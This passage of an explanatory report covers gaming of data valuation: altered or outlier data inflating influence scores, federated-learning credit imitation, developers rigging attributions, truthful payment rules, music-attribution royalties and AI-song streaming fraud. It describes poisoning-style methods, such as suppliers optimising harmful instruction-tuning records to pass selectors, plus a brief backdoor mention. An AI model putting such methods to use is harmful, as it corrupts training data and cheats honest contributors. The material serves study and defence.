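| Shakespeare | Small text generator | TRAK | Not tested | 263% |

One digit was not among the 100 most influential examples for any test image before it was altered, but it was for 105 test images afterward. Random noise of the same strength made almost no difference to pay on MNIST. On the photographs, it raised the attacker's share from 0.95 to 1.25 percent, so some of the gain there did not require carefully chosen changes.

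The percentages can make the attacks look more lucrative than they are, because honest pay is sometimes tiny. In a larger test with 60,000 photographs, the Shadow Attack raised pay twentyfold, but only from 0.09 to 1.81 percent of the money. Wang and colleagues measured only pay, not whether the altered images were worse to train on than the originals.

Two changes to the developer's procedure failed to stop the attacks. Training on randomly cropped or distorted versions of the images as well as the originals reduced the gains for logistic regression but increased them for ResNet-18. Paying only for influence on test images that the model classified correctly still left the attacker with two to eight times the honest pay. Keeping the weights secret doesn't help much either, since an attacker with full access to the logistic regression model earned 662 percent, barely more than the 644 percent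 in the table.

All of these tests had one attacker among honest contributors. The total payment is fixed, so any extra money the attacker gets comes from the others. If everyone altered their data equally well, their shares would probably return to about where they started, and the developer would have a training set full of altered images.

### Why unusual examples score high

An influence score is a product of two gradients, with the Hessian as a correction. Without the correction, its magnitude depends on three things:

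score = (size of training gradient) × (size of test gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. A contributor can raise the score by making the training gradient larger or by turning it towards the test gradient.

The Outlier Attack makes the gradient larger. In logistic regression with two categories, the size of the gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If an attacker lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, this factor rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the score grows about fiftyfold as long as the other terms barely change. Yu and colleagues removed the same factor from their language model scores.

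The attacker changes the image to raise its score on the old model, but the developer calculates pay from its score on the new one. Wang and colleagues proved that the scores differ little between the two models when the attacker changes only a few examples. If k of n examples change, the scores shift on the order of k/n. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, so it covers logistic regression but not neural networks, although the attack worked on those too.

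A training example with a large gradient can score as highly influential on test cases it has little to do with. *RelatIF* (2020) shows how one outlier can become the most influential example for several test cases. Suppose the test gradient has size 1. An ordinary training example whose gradient has size 1 and points the same way scores 1, while an outlier whose gradient has size 10 and is 60 degrees off scores 10 × 0.5 = 5. *RelatIF* proposes scoring examples by the angle alone, which gives the ordinary example 1 and the outlier 0.5. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that influence functions often picked out atypical images, whereas a method based on the angle picked images that looked like the test image.

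Sindlinger and colleagues also removed gradient size from their scores to keep outliers from dominating. But Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, observe that gradient size significantly affects training, so ignoring it discards information about influence. Contributors can also still manipulate the gradient's angle.

Some measures reward unusual data by definition. A memorization score is the probability that a model labels an example correctly when that example is in its training set, minus the probability when it is not. An ordinary image of a 7 scores close to zero because the model can learn to recognize it from the other 7s. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) raises these scores by treating each image as a matrix of numbers and replacing it with its pseudoinverse, a generalized form of the matrix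 inverse. A seller can do this without knowing the other data or the exact scoring method. The paper also argues that highly accurate models are open to this manipulation unless their training limits how much any single example can change the result.

A market can't refuse to pay for all unusual data, because some of it is especially valuable. A hospital's records of a rare disease may be the only ones from which a model can learn to recognize it. But such records are hard to distinguish from common ones that someone has altered to look rare.

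To detect fragile scores, Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculated how far each score could move under small changes to the training data. They could guarantee the order of 68.7 percent of the pairs of training images they compared, while the standard analysis could guarantee none. They also ranked images by self-influence, which measures how unusual an image is to the model, and found 94 percent of the wrong labels in the top fifth. That result is promising for finding errors, but the Outlier Attack keeps the correct labels, and a self-influence check would presumably flag honest rare data too.

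Contributors who want to hide their influence can exploit a different error. Influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has many parameters relative to its training examples, even if the model is a logistic regression. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) describes simple poisoning attacks that a check based on ordinary influence functions would miss, but one based on the paper's corrected version would catch.

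### Earning credit in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties train a model together without sharing their data. A group of hospitals might do this to protect patient records. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains it on their own data and returns the changes to its weights, which the server then averages. Since the server cannot see the data, it has to estimate each participant's contribution from these changes.

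In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues set up ten participants, each with about 3,000 images from only some of the categories. The server scored the participants using a version of the Shapley value adapted to federated learning. The attacker was usually the participant with the lowest score, and had an image generator already trained on similar images.

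In each round, the attacker generates a small batch of images from categories missing from their own data, and mixes them with their real images. The generator's output depends on a list of numbers, z, which the attacker adjusts to minimize

L(z) = (1 − cos θ) + |size of synthetic gradient − size of reference gradient| + classification loss

The reference gradient is the direction in which the shared model has recently been moving. Every participant can work it out from the models the server sends. The first term turns the synthetic gradient toward that direction, and the second keeps its size normal. The third makes sure the model can still learn the right categories from the synthetic images.

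With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attacker's share of the credit rose from 5.5 to 16.8 percent, and their rank rose from tenth to second. Across nine combinations of model and data set, the attacker started last and finished between second and seventh, with 7 to 17 percent of the credit, compared with 10 percent each under an equal split. In most cases the attacker's initial share was zero or nearly zero, partly because Gao and colleagues subtracted the lowest score from everyone's before calculating shares.

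Most of the honest participants lost credit, though a few kept theirs or gained slightly. Participants who already ranked high gained little from the attack, so those whose data contributes least have the strongest incentive to try it.

The model's accuracy changed by between −4.4 and +7.1 percentage points, and fell in six of the nine cases. It is less clear that the attacker cheated in the case with the largest rise, because images from missing categories can help a model, and the attacker may have earned some of the extra credit. That argument is much weaker in the six cases where accuracy fell.

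Another test separated the effect of imitation from any benefit of the synthetic images. The attacker generated no images and only sent the server an update that pointed in the reference direction. This moved the last-place participant up to seventh, while the full attack moved them up to fourth.

*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) takes imitation further by having the attacker predict the next shared model from the last few and send the server something close to the prediction. This exploits the way some servers judge participants by how closely their model matches the average, on the assumption that the closest contributed most. The attack worked against five valuation methods, even though the attacker's own data was poor, and it preserved the accuracy of the shared model.

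The usual defenses look for participants who are trying to damage the model. Gao and colleagues tested one that discards changes that are far from most of the others. The attacker accounted for at most 2 percent of the participants it flagged, whereas random guessing would have yielded 10 percent, so almost all the changes it discarded came from honest participants. Xu and colleagues tried six countermeasures, including two widely used methods for filtering out extreme changes, and found them all inadequate.

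Song (2025), in *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, found the same problem in simulated markets that pay sellers for gradients. The filters rejected honest sellers whose contributions varied a lot, and the market paid malicious sellers whose contributions closely resembled one another. No such market operates at scale yet.

Contributors therefore have to tailor their manipulation to the score being used. Making data look unusual worked well under the top-k rule, but when Gao and colleagues adapted the Outlier Attack to federated learning, a participant fell from second place to fifth. Their own attack moved the same participant up to first.

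### When the developer manipulates the scores

A developer can also change whose data looks influential without altering any data. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) consider a dishonest developer who trains the model, calculates the influence scores and may be working with one of the sellers. The seller might hold DNA records, which are expensive to collect and impossible to alter, so having the developer raise the scores of existing records would be an attractive way to earn more.

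The developer looks for a second model that is close to the honestly trained one and almost as accurate, but in which the seller's example ranks higher in influence. The search raises the influence of this target example and lowers the average influence of the examples that currently outrank it. Yadav and colleagues tried this with logistic regression on image features from a pretrained neural network. They picked 50 target images from each of three data sets and tried to make each one the most influential.

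| Data set | Success with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Best success rate | Accuracy lost at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Giving the target more weight in training was never enough to put it in first place. The attack was less reliable when the developer did not know which test examples would determine the scores. Yadav and colleagues also proved that in some data sets no logistic regression model can put a particular example near the top of the ranking, so manipulation is not always possible.

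The developer could try to invent the scores instead, but an auditor who can submit test examples could catch this, because real influence scores follow a mathematical pattern that made-up numbers would break. The scores from the manipulated model are real and correct for that model, but the developer chose the model dishonestly.

Some developers who want a fairer model use influence scores to decide how much each training example should count. An attacker may want to sabotage this process rather than make money. One way is to multiply all the weights of a logistic regression model by a constant, which changes its confidence and influence scores but not its predictions. In tests on credit and criminal justice data, this attack changed the final model's gap in favorable prediction rates between groups by up to 16 percent.

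Both attacks are possible because many models can make nearly the same predictions while depending on different examples, so a contributor's influence depends partly on which of these models the developer ended up with. Yadav and colleagues suggest requiring a cryptographic proof of honest training, or checking that the model minimizes the training loss. The second check would be hard to apply to language models, because their training normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum.

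### Evidence from language models

None of these experiments manipulated influence scores for a large language model. The text generator that Wang and colleagues attacked had four layers and predicted Shakespeare one character at a time. The attacker submitted 20 passages and replaced 15 of the 64 characters in each. A spell-checker would probably flag these changes. The gain grew from 263 to 738 percent when the developer used more than twice as much text, but the larger training set was still only about as long as a big novel.

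For larger models, influence scores are unreliable even if every contributor is honest. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that an earlier method, which altered influential examples to change a model's behavior, worked reliably only on image models. This unreliability is a bigger obstacle for people who want to change a model's answers than for contributors paid by their influence score, who only need the score to go up.

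Contributors may be able to raise their data's measured influence by copying the style of the test questions. Decoys that did this defeated TRAK in tests by Yu and colleagues. Their improved scoring worked well against these decoys. In one test, it increased the share of true sources recovered by a simple gradient method from 1 to 100 percent. However, they had not designed the decoys to beat the new scoring, as a paid contributor might.

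The closest evidence from larger models concerns data selection. Developers often score a pool of instructions and answers and train only on the highest-scoring ones. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, tested an attack on this process with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. A supplier with harmful records wrote several versions of each and submitted the one that scored highest on a copy of the developer's selector. With one selector, the harmful records' share of the selected data rose from 1.2 times their share of the pool to 6.1 times. That selector scored difficulty rather than influence, but a supplier who only wanted to be paid could use the same method.

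Some selectors were not vulnerable, but a selector that resisted one type of harmful record could favor another. Ren and colleagues therefore combined two checks. They flagged suppliers whose records the selector chose far more often than chance would explain, then kept only records that two dissimilar selectors both ranked highly. In one test, this cut the harmful records' share of the selected data from 3.6 times their share of the pool to 0.7 times. In another, it cut their share from 6.7 times to zero. The first check counts records by supplier, so a supplier who spread records across many accounts would be harder to flag.

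## Payment rules designed to make honest reporting pay

Most defenses against copied and altered data try to detect the manipulation. A market could instead choose a payment rule under which manipulation earns nothing extra. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if no participant can gain by misreporting. Auction theorists have known of such rules since the 1960s, and researchers have recently adapted them to data. Each rule gives contributors a reason to be honest about one thing, such as what their data costs them, but only under assumptions that a real market may not meet.

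### Threshold payments

Sharing data has a cost. A hospital has to remove patients' names from its records, for example, and only the hospital knows how much work that takes. Suppose a buyer needs one data set, and two sellers, A and B, have equally good ones. Sharing costs A 3 and B 5. The buyer asks both sellers for their costs and buys from the one that reports the lower cost.

If the buyer paid the reported cost, A would do best to report slightly less than 5. But A has to guess B's cost, and might guess too high and report 6. B would then make the sale even though A could have supplied the data more cheaply.

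A threshold payment removes the reason to exaggerate costs. The buyer pays the winner the highest cost the winner could have reported and still won. For A, this is B's cost of 5.

| A's reported cost | Outcome | A's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | A sells for 5 | 2 |
| 4.9 | A sells for 5 | 2 |
| 6 | B sells for 6 | 0 |

B can't gain by lying either. If B reported 2, B would win but receive only 3 for data that costs 5 to share. A seller's report affects whether they make the sale but not the price they get. The buyer, however, pays 2 more than A's actual cost.

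The economist Roger Myerson worked out a general version, which also covers markets that use only part of a seller's data. Let f(u) be the amount of the data that the market uses if the seller reports a cost of u per unit. A seller who reports c receives

payment = c × f(c) + ∫ f(u) du

where the integral runs from c upwards. In the example, f is 1 for reports below 5 and 0 above, so A receives 3 + 2 = 5. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, prove that no other rule costs the buyer less while keeping sellers honest and covering their costs.

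The formula works only if reporting a higher cost never leads the market to use more of a seller's data. This condition holds when the market finds the best combination of data exactly, but with many data sets it would have to approximate. *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) designs auctions for data that chatbots look up and finds that almost all natural approximation methods violate the equivalent condition. It adds a step that restores the condition and still guarantees about 63 percent of the best possible result.

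### Why data values make poor prices

Leave-one-out and Data Shapley measure what data is worth to the buyer, not what it costs the seller to share. Suppose the buyer in the example gets a benefit of 10 from the data and pays the chosen seller the data's leave-one-out or Shapley value. Both values are 10 because the buyer uses only one data set. B can now gain 5 by reporting a cost of 2 and taking the sale from A. A can respond by reporting 1, and the buyer can no longer tell from the reports who has the lower cost.

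Sellers may also exaggerate their costs under these rules. If the market uses some data from everyone, it uses less from a seller who reports a higher cost, so that seller's real costs fall. Exaggerating is profitable if the seller's pay falls by less than their real costs do. Fan and colleagues simulated a buyer who estimates an average by combining the estimates of three sellers. One seller had a true cost of 5 but earned the most by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under Data Shapley. The false report of 8 raised the combined cost of estimation errors and data sharing by 8 percent.

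Their evidence on language models is thinner. In one simulation, they used a published formula for how a model's loss depends on the mix of its pretraining data, but they chose the formula's parameters at random and did not train a model. They compared the sizes of different truthful payments, and the results agreed with the theory. They also simulated payments to contributors whose material a model retrieves to answer medical questions. Neither simulation shows how real sellers would behave.

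The buyer may also lie. Suppose one seller has a cost of 3, and one buyer would get a benefit of 10. The seller's threshold payment is 10, the highest cost at which the trade is worthwhile. To keep the buyer honest as well, the market should charge it the lowest benefit at which the trade is worthwhile, which is 3. The market then pays out 10, collects 3 and has to find the other 7 elsewhere. Fan and colleagues prove that, in general, when both sides have private information, a market that keeps them honest must sometimes lose money, make someone worse off or miss worthwhile trades.

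Threshold payments can also exceed the value of the data when data sets are useful only together. In the earlier translation example, A owns the English and French sentences and B owns the table that matches them. Suppose the full set is worth 10 to the buyer, each of A's sets costs 1 to share and B's table costs 2. A could report a total cost of up to 8 and the purchase would still be worthwhile. The same is true of B, so the buyer owes each of them 8, or 16 in total, for data worth 10. If A puts the two sets of sentences in separate accounts, each account's threshold is 7, and A's pay rises from 8 to 14. Each account still does best by reporting its true cost, but contributors can earn more by using false names.

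A market can avoid cost reports by letting sellers set prices. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which buyers use data valuation to decide whether the data is worth the price. Sellers no longer report their costs, so they can't misreport them, but they still have a reason to inflate the valuation.

### Sabotage during the evaluation

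In federated learning, participants can cheat while the server measures what their data is worth. To calculate leave-one-out or Shapley values, the server trains a model on everyone's data, then asks the participants to retrain it on many smaller subsets of that data. The server can't easily check what data they use.

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who trains the full model honestly and cheats only when the model is retrained without some of the data to measure that data's value. Suppose a participant has two blocks of data and the full model scores 10. Removing either block alone would lower the score to 9, so each block has a leave-one-out value of 1. When the server asks for a model without one block, the participant corrupts the other, and the score drops to 4. Each block now appears to be worth 6, so the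 participant's total rises from 2 to 12, even though the full model still scores 10.

The same trick works on Data Shapley because a participant's value is a weighted sum of the scores of all these models, and some of the weights are negative. A participant's weight for a selection is negative if they own a smaller share of the blocks in it than of all blocks. Someone who owns 4 of the 12 blocks would therefore sabotage the model trained on one of their blocks and three of other people's. If they own a larger share of the selection than of all blocks, they try to raise the score, for example by training on all their data when the server asked for one block.

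Zheng and colleagues tested this with three simulated participants. The table shows how much the attack raised the cheater's value. Beta Shapley is another semivalue.

| Valuation | Predicting rents | Bank marketing | Predicting diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Data Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
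| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large because the honest values were close to zero. In the rent test, the value rose from about 0.004 to 2. Banzhaf, which resists copying, did worse than Data Shapley in two of the three tests. The attack can also harm a model trained on data selected using these values. When the server in the rent test kept only the two blocks with the highest Shapley values, the attack lowered the model's accuracy from 89.9 to 83.5 percent.

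Truth-Shapley, which Zheng and colleagues propose as the remedy, calculates a Shapley value for each participant's complete data set. With two participants, A's value is

½ × V(A) + ½ × [V(A and B) − V(B)]

The model trained on both data sets already exists, and A takes no part in training the model that uses only B's data. A can therefore affect only V(A), and sabotaging it would lower A's own value. A second Shapley calculation divides each participant's value among their blocks. Participants might still distort this division, but not the total.

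This guarantee requires participants to believe that their real data gives the best score in every group they join. Zheng and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that people who share in the model's revenue have no reason to damage it. It excludes anyone who wants to poison the model, a case they leave to future work. The zeros in the table don't test this assumption, because the simulated participant cheated only on incomplete data sets, which Truth-Shapley ignores when it calculates a participant's total.

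### Scoring data on a hidden validation set

Truth-Shapley assumes that participants trained the full model on their real data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that gives participants a reason to submit their real data. The rule applies to Bayesian models, which start with prior probabilities for their parameters and update them using data.

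A trusted mediator collects the data and holds a validation set, T, that none of the contributors has seen. The value of a data set D is

V(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T)

where p(T) is the probability that the model gave to the validation data before training, and p(T | D) is the probability after training on D. Contributors therefore earn more if their data makes the model better at predicting the hidden cases.

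Suppose the validation set contains one patient, and the model initially gives this patient a 50 percent probability of heart disease. A hospital's real records imply 80 percent. The table shows the value the hospital should expect from different submissions if it believes its own records, calculated using natural logarithms.

| Submission | Model's prediction | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the records | 60% | 0.10 |
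| All the real records | 80% | 0.19 |
| The records plus copies | 95% | 0.05 |

Duplicate records make the model overconfident, and confident mistakes carry a large penalty under logarithmic scoring. In general, the expected value is highest when the model's probabilities match the contributor's beliefs. A hospital with no information does best by submitting nothing, because made-up records have a negative expected value.

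Accuracy would not have this effect, because all three submissions lead the model to predict heart disease and so would get the same score. Sim and colleagues point out that a contributor paid for accuracy might add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, as long as it didn't change the model's answers on the validation set.

If the mediator paid each contributor V(D) for their data alone, each would do best by reporting honestly, whatever the others did. But this rule ignores overlap between contributors' data. In one example, a contributor with 300 unique records had a value of 0.131, while another, whose 250 records were all copies of a third contributor's, had 0.135. To account for overlap, Sim and colleagues calculate Shapley values or other semivalues from the scores of all possible groups of contributors. In the example, the Shapley values were 0.049 for the contributor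 with unique records and 0.042 for the one with duplicated records.

Semivalue payments still reward honest reporting because contributors can affect only the scores of groups they belong to, and raising any of those scores raises their pay. If they believe the others are honest, they maximize all of these scores at once by submitting their real data. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to cheat. With Shapley values, no other equilibrium gives the contributors higher expected total pay. The proof doesn't cover contributors who expect others to cheat.

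The validation set has to stay secret, because a contributor who knew it could discard any data that didn't help to predict it. If the mediator has no validation set, it can hold back part of each contributor's data and use it to score everyone else. It must not score contributors on their own held-back data, because they could choose the rest of their data to match. Scoring contributors on each other's data also lets one of them lower the others' pay. In tests without a separate validation set, a contributor who added mislabeled data reduced the other contributors' pay as well as their own.

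Fixed budgets weaken the guarantee. The mediator can scale the payments down, but has to choose the scaling factor before seeing the data so that contributors can't influence it. If the mediator also caps the payments, anyone whose value is above the cap can cheat a little without being paid less. In a test with a cap, a contributor who submitted three copies of their data earned the same as an honest one.

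Sim and colleagues compared honest reporting with five ways of cheating, including withholding half of the data, duplicating the data and mislabeling some of it. Honest contributors earned the most on average in tests on artificial data, heart disease records and power plant measurements. But when the researchers added enough noise to the validation set, withholding or corrupting data sometimes earned more, because doing so made the model less confident. The five ways of cheating were also simple. Unlike the attacks in the influence-score experiments, none involved optimizing the data against the payment rule.

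### What the rules depend on

| | Threshold payments | Truth-Shapley | Hidden validation set with semivalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages honesty about | Costs | Data used in the evaluation | Data submitted |
| Identity | One account per seller | One account per participant | One account per contributor |
| Prior knowledge | The market knows what each mix of data is worth to the buyer | Participants believe their real data is best for the model | Everyone agrees on the model and its prior probabilities |
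| Trusted evaluator | Chooses the data and calculates the payments | Scores the models | Sees the data and keeps the validation set secret |
| Misbehavior left open | Altering data to look more useful | Submitting false data from the start | Overstating costs |

All three rules assume that contributors don't collude. In the first example, B could agree to report a cost of 9. A would then receive 9 instead of 5 and could give B some of the extra 4.

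Collusion also makes the sabotage that Truth-Shapley prevents profitable again. Suppose two of three participants cooperate, and the server trains a model on data from only one of them and the third participant. For each point they lower that model's score, their joint value rises by a sixth of a point. One participant with two accounts could do the same.

Under the rule Sim and colleagues propose, a hospital could give its records to a partner that has none, and both could submit them. If the mediator removes duplicates before training, this can raise their joint Shapley value, just as copying data across accounts can. Sim and colleagues suggest checking business registrations, but that would not prevent such sharing.

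These rules depend on an evaluator that may not be trustworthy. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) compared 12 common ways of filling in missing entries before training. Leave-one-out and Shapley-based values changed with the method, so a buyer who runs the valuation could choose a method that lowers the price. Sellers also have to hand over their data before they learn what the buyer will pay. An independent evaluator would help, but it would need access to the data or the models, and if the valuation uses a hidden validation set, the evaluator could sell its contents to contributors.

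Even if the assumptions hold, incentive compatibility only means that a contributor can't increase their pay by lying. It doesn't deter contributors who care more about influence than pay.

Nobody appears to have deployed any of these rules in a working data market. One obstacle is that exact values require repeated retraining, which *A Theory of Data Acquisition and Pricing at Scale* describes as infeasible in practice. Sim and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the mediator estimates the semivalues from a random sample of groups, as long as the estimates are right on average. That makes the rule practical for a few dozen hospitals with small models, but a language model's training data can come from millions of websites, whose owners have not agreed on a model or even to take part.

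## Music royalties based on influence over generated songs

The music industry has begun to include measured influence in contracts. In September 2025, STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, launched a license for companies that train music generators. Part of the money goes to the rights holders of works that influenced each generated song. There is no documented case of anyone gaming royalties of this kind, but this is weak evidence that they are hard to game, because few musicians can take part so far and there appear to be no published figures for their earnings.

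### How the Swedish license pays

The first licensee is Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, the license requires "neutral, third-party attribution technology", and STIM's preferred provider is the startup Sureel.

Songfox pays once for training and again for the music its users generate. STIM divides the training money equally among all the works in the license, and the output money according to each work's influence. Where attribution is unreliable, STIM relies instead on how the works were used in the service's training data. It calls attribution relatively new and untested, and initially requires monthly analyses from licensees to evaluate the technology.

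Suppose the license covers 1,000 works, the training money is 1,000, and one generated song earns 100 for the rights holders. The training money is split equally, so each work gets 1. A work with 20 percent of the influence on the song gets another 20. The equal split rewards registering more works. A composer who divides one long piece into four would collect almost 4 for training instead of 1.

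Sureel's method is proprietary. Citing a patent, *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* reports that the software learns "static attribution vectors" while the model trains and uses them to estimate each training example's percentage of influence on an output. Developers have to build it into training, so musicians can't use it to work out what they are owed by Suno and Udio, two large music generators that were trained without it.

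Musical AI, a Canadian company that launched its platform in 2024, also calculates what percentage of an output comes from each source, according to RouteNote. Its clients include SoundBreak AI, and AI Musicpreneur reports that Musical AI's latest funding round was $4.5 million. Neither Musical AI nor Sureel appears to have published enough for outsiders to check its percentages. In June 2026, the main US association of music publishers announced agreements with Udio and another generator, Klay, but the parties have not disclosed how songwriters will be paid, according to The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud*.

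That same month, Warner Music Group, one of the three largest music companies, agreed to buy Sureel. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that Sureel will remain a standalone platform for the whole industry. But Warner's own songs could compete for the royalties that Sureel's software divides, so Warner would have a motive to favor them. Yadav and colleagues showed that a developer can favor one seller while reporting real influence scores. There is no evidence that Sureel has favored anyone.

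### Influence and resemblance

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed public test of influence-based music royalties. It measures each training piece's influence by its leave-one-out value, which is how much the log probability of the model producing a given song would change if the piece were removed from the training data. The song is a sequence of events, such as notes, and a piece's influence on the song is the sum of its influence on each event. A platform could therefore calculate royalties for a short clip as well as a full song, by multiplying each piece's share of the influence by what the clip or song earns.

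Deng and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical piano music and another on 28,000 excerpts of pop songs. They compared fast gradient-based estimates of influence with the results of retraining the models without random groups of pieces. The better method's rank correlation with the retraining results was 0.35 for piano and 0.41 for pop, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. These estimates are far better than chance, but royalties based on them would rank many works in the wrong order.

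Musical similarity predicted the retraining results much less well. On the pop songs, three automatic measures of similarity had correlations between 0.01 and 0.07 with those results. The few most influential pieces sounded more like the generated songs than the rest did, but so did some pieces with strongly negative influence, meaning that training on them made the model less likely to generate those songs. Other pieces had high influence scores but didn't resemble the output. When Deng and colleagues removed these and retrained the model, it became less likely to produce the generated music, so a royalty based on similarity would underpay the people who wrote those pieces.

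### Imitations built to match the attribution system

A contributor could make music to suit the attribution system and divert royalties from original works. They would generate songs with the model, find out which kinds of work get credit for the popular songs, and produce tracks with the same features as those works. If the system measures influence, they would also have to get the tracks into the next training run, because a track can't influence a model that never trained on it. STIM requires a new license for each retraining, so the opportunity would recur with every version.

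Suppose one hit accounts for 60 percent of the influence on a popular type of generated song. An imitator adds two tracks that the attribution system can't distinguish from the hit. If the three tracks split that 60 percent equally, the hit's share drops to 20 percent and the imitator collects 40 percent, even if the generated songs sound the same as before. Near-copies divert money in the same way under Data Shapley, but imitations are harder to catch. A new melody in the same style would pass a check for copied recordings, and copyright generally protects particular works, not styles.

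How well imitating a hit song works depends on what the system measures. Under exact leave-one-out, a close imitation would act like a copy, so the hit would lose most of its pay and the imitator would gain little. Gradient-based scores don't cancel out this way, so both songs could score high. If the system only compares how songs sound, the imitation could earn royalties without affecting the model at all.

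Music Business Worldwide's *What does an attribution engine actually do?* points out that basic audio similarity methods reward quantity over quality and often miss a short use of a famous guitar riff in a different genre. A contributor paid this way may earn more from a hundred generic tracks than from one memorable riff.

The payout rule also affects how royalties are distributed. Deng and colleagues simulated paying royalties only to the K most influential training pieces for each of 500 generated songs. The table shows the percentage of all royalties that went to the top 1 percent of training pieces.

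| Pieces paid per song (K) | Equal shares | Shares weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 10.8% |

They present K as a way to choose between rewarding the most influential musicians and spreading the income. K also affects which imitations make money. When K is 1, an imitation earns nothing unless it outranks the original, and then it takes all of the song's royalties. When K is 500 and the shares are equal, a mediocre imitation can earn money, but each place is worth only 0.2 percent of the royalties, so the imitator needs a lot of tracks. AI generators can produce those cheaply, so a larger K helps people who mass-produce imitations as well as minor musicians.

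### Deliberately unusual music

The opposite strategy is to make music unlike anything else in the catalogue, for example with odd tunings or rare combinations of instruments. This can work because some influence scores tend to overrate outliers.

If the scores are accurate, strange music earns money only when people want generated songs that draw on it. A 30 percent share of a song that earns 10 is worth 3, while a 1 percent share of a song that earns 1,000 is worth 10. The strategy becomes lucrative when inaccurate scores give an outlier a small share of many popular songs it did not influence.

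As with rare medical records, it would be hard for a payment system to distinguish a musician who supplies the only zither recordings in a catalogue from someone who added a zither just to get a high score. Nobody appears to have tested whether imitation or deliberately unusual music can raise scores in a commercial attribution system.

### Evidence from streaming fraud

Streaming royalties have a longer record of abuse. Spotify and many other services pool their revenue and divide it in proportion to plays, so every fake play takes money from other musicians.

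Michael Smith, of North Carolina, used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to play them billions of times, collecting more than $8 million. He ran the scheme from 2017 to 2024 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*), using up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, 2026, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*).

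Smith needed so many songs to avoid detection. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports his own estimate of 661,440 plays a day at the peak, which at about half a cent per play would earn over $1.2 million a year. That many plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to about 66 each a day. The body that distributes certain streaming royalties in the US eventually asked how he could produce so much music, and Smith and his representatives denied that it was AI-generated.

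Spotify now pays only for songs with at least 1,000 plays, but a song with 66 plays a day would reach that threshold in just over two weeks. Dividing each subscriber's fee only among the musicians that subscriber played would do more to deter bots. Suppose two subscribers pay 10 each, and one of them is a bot that accounts for 90 percent of the plays. If the service pools the fees, the bot's owner collects 18. If it divides each fee separately, the owner only gets back the 10 paid for the subscription.

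Figures from the streaming service Deezer suggest that AI has made it easier to produce songs for this kind of fraud. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but they account for only 1 to 3 percent of plays. In 2025, up to 85 percent of the plays of these tracks were fraudulent. The share of uploaders who cheated could be lower, since a few bot operators could produce most of the plays.

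Influence royalties would share some of the features that attracted Smith. Contributors would compete for a common pot, AI makes extra tracks almost free, and a cheat could avoid attention by spreading the gains over many tracks. But Smith could generate plays whenever he liked, whereas a contributor gains influence only if a developer accepts their music and trains on it. Imitations would also be harder to detect than bots, because an imitation looks like any other song in its genre, while bots leave evidence such as accounts that never stop playing.

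The legal position also differs. Smith deceived the services about whether anyone was listening, but someone who writes and registers their own imitations may not have lied to anybody, and their influence on the model may be real.

Contributors could still use bots to inflate their royalties under an influence-based system. Because royalties depend on what the generated songs earn, a contributor could prompt the model for songs that draw on their own tracks, release those songs and have bots play them. The attribution scores would be correct, since only the plays would be fake.

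### Closed catalogues, identity checks and audits

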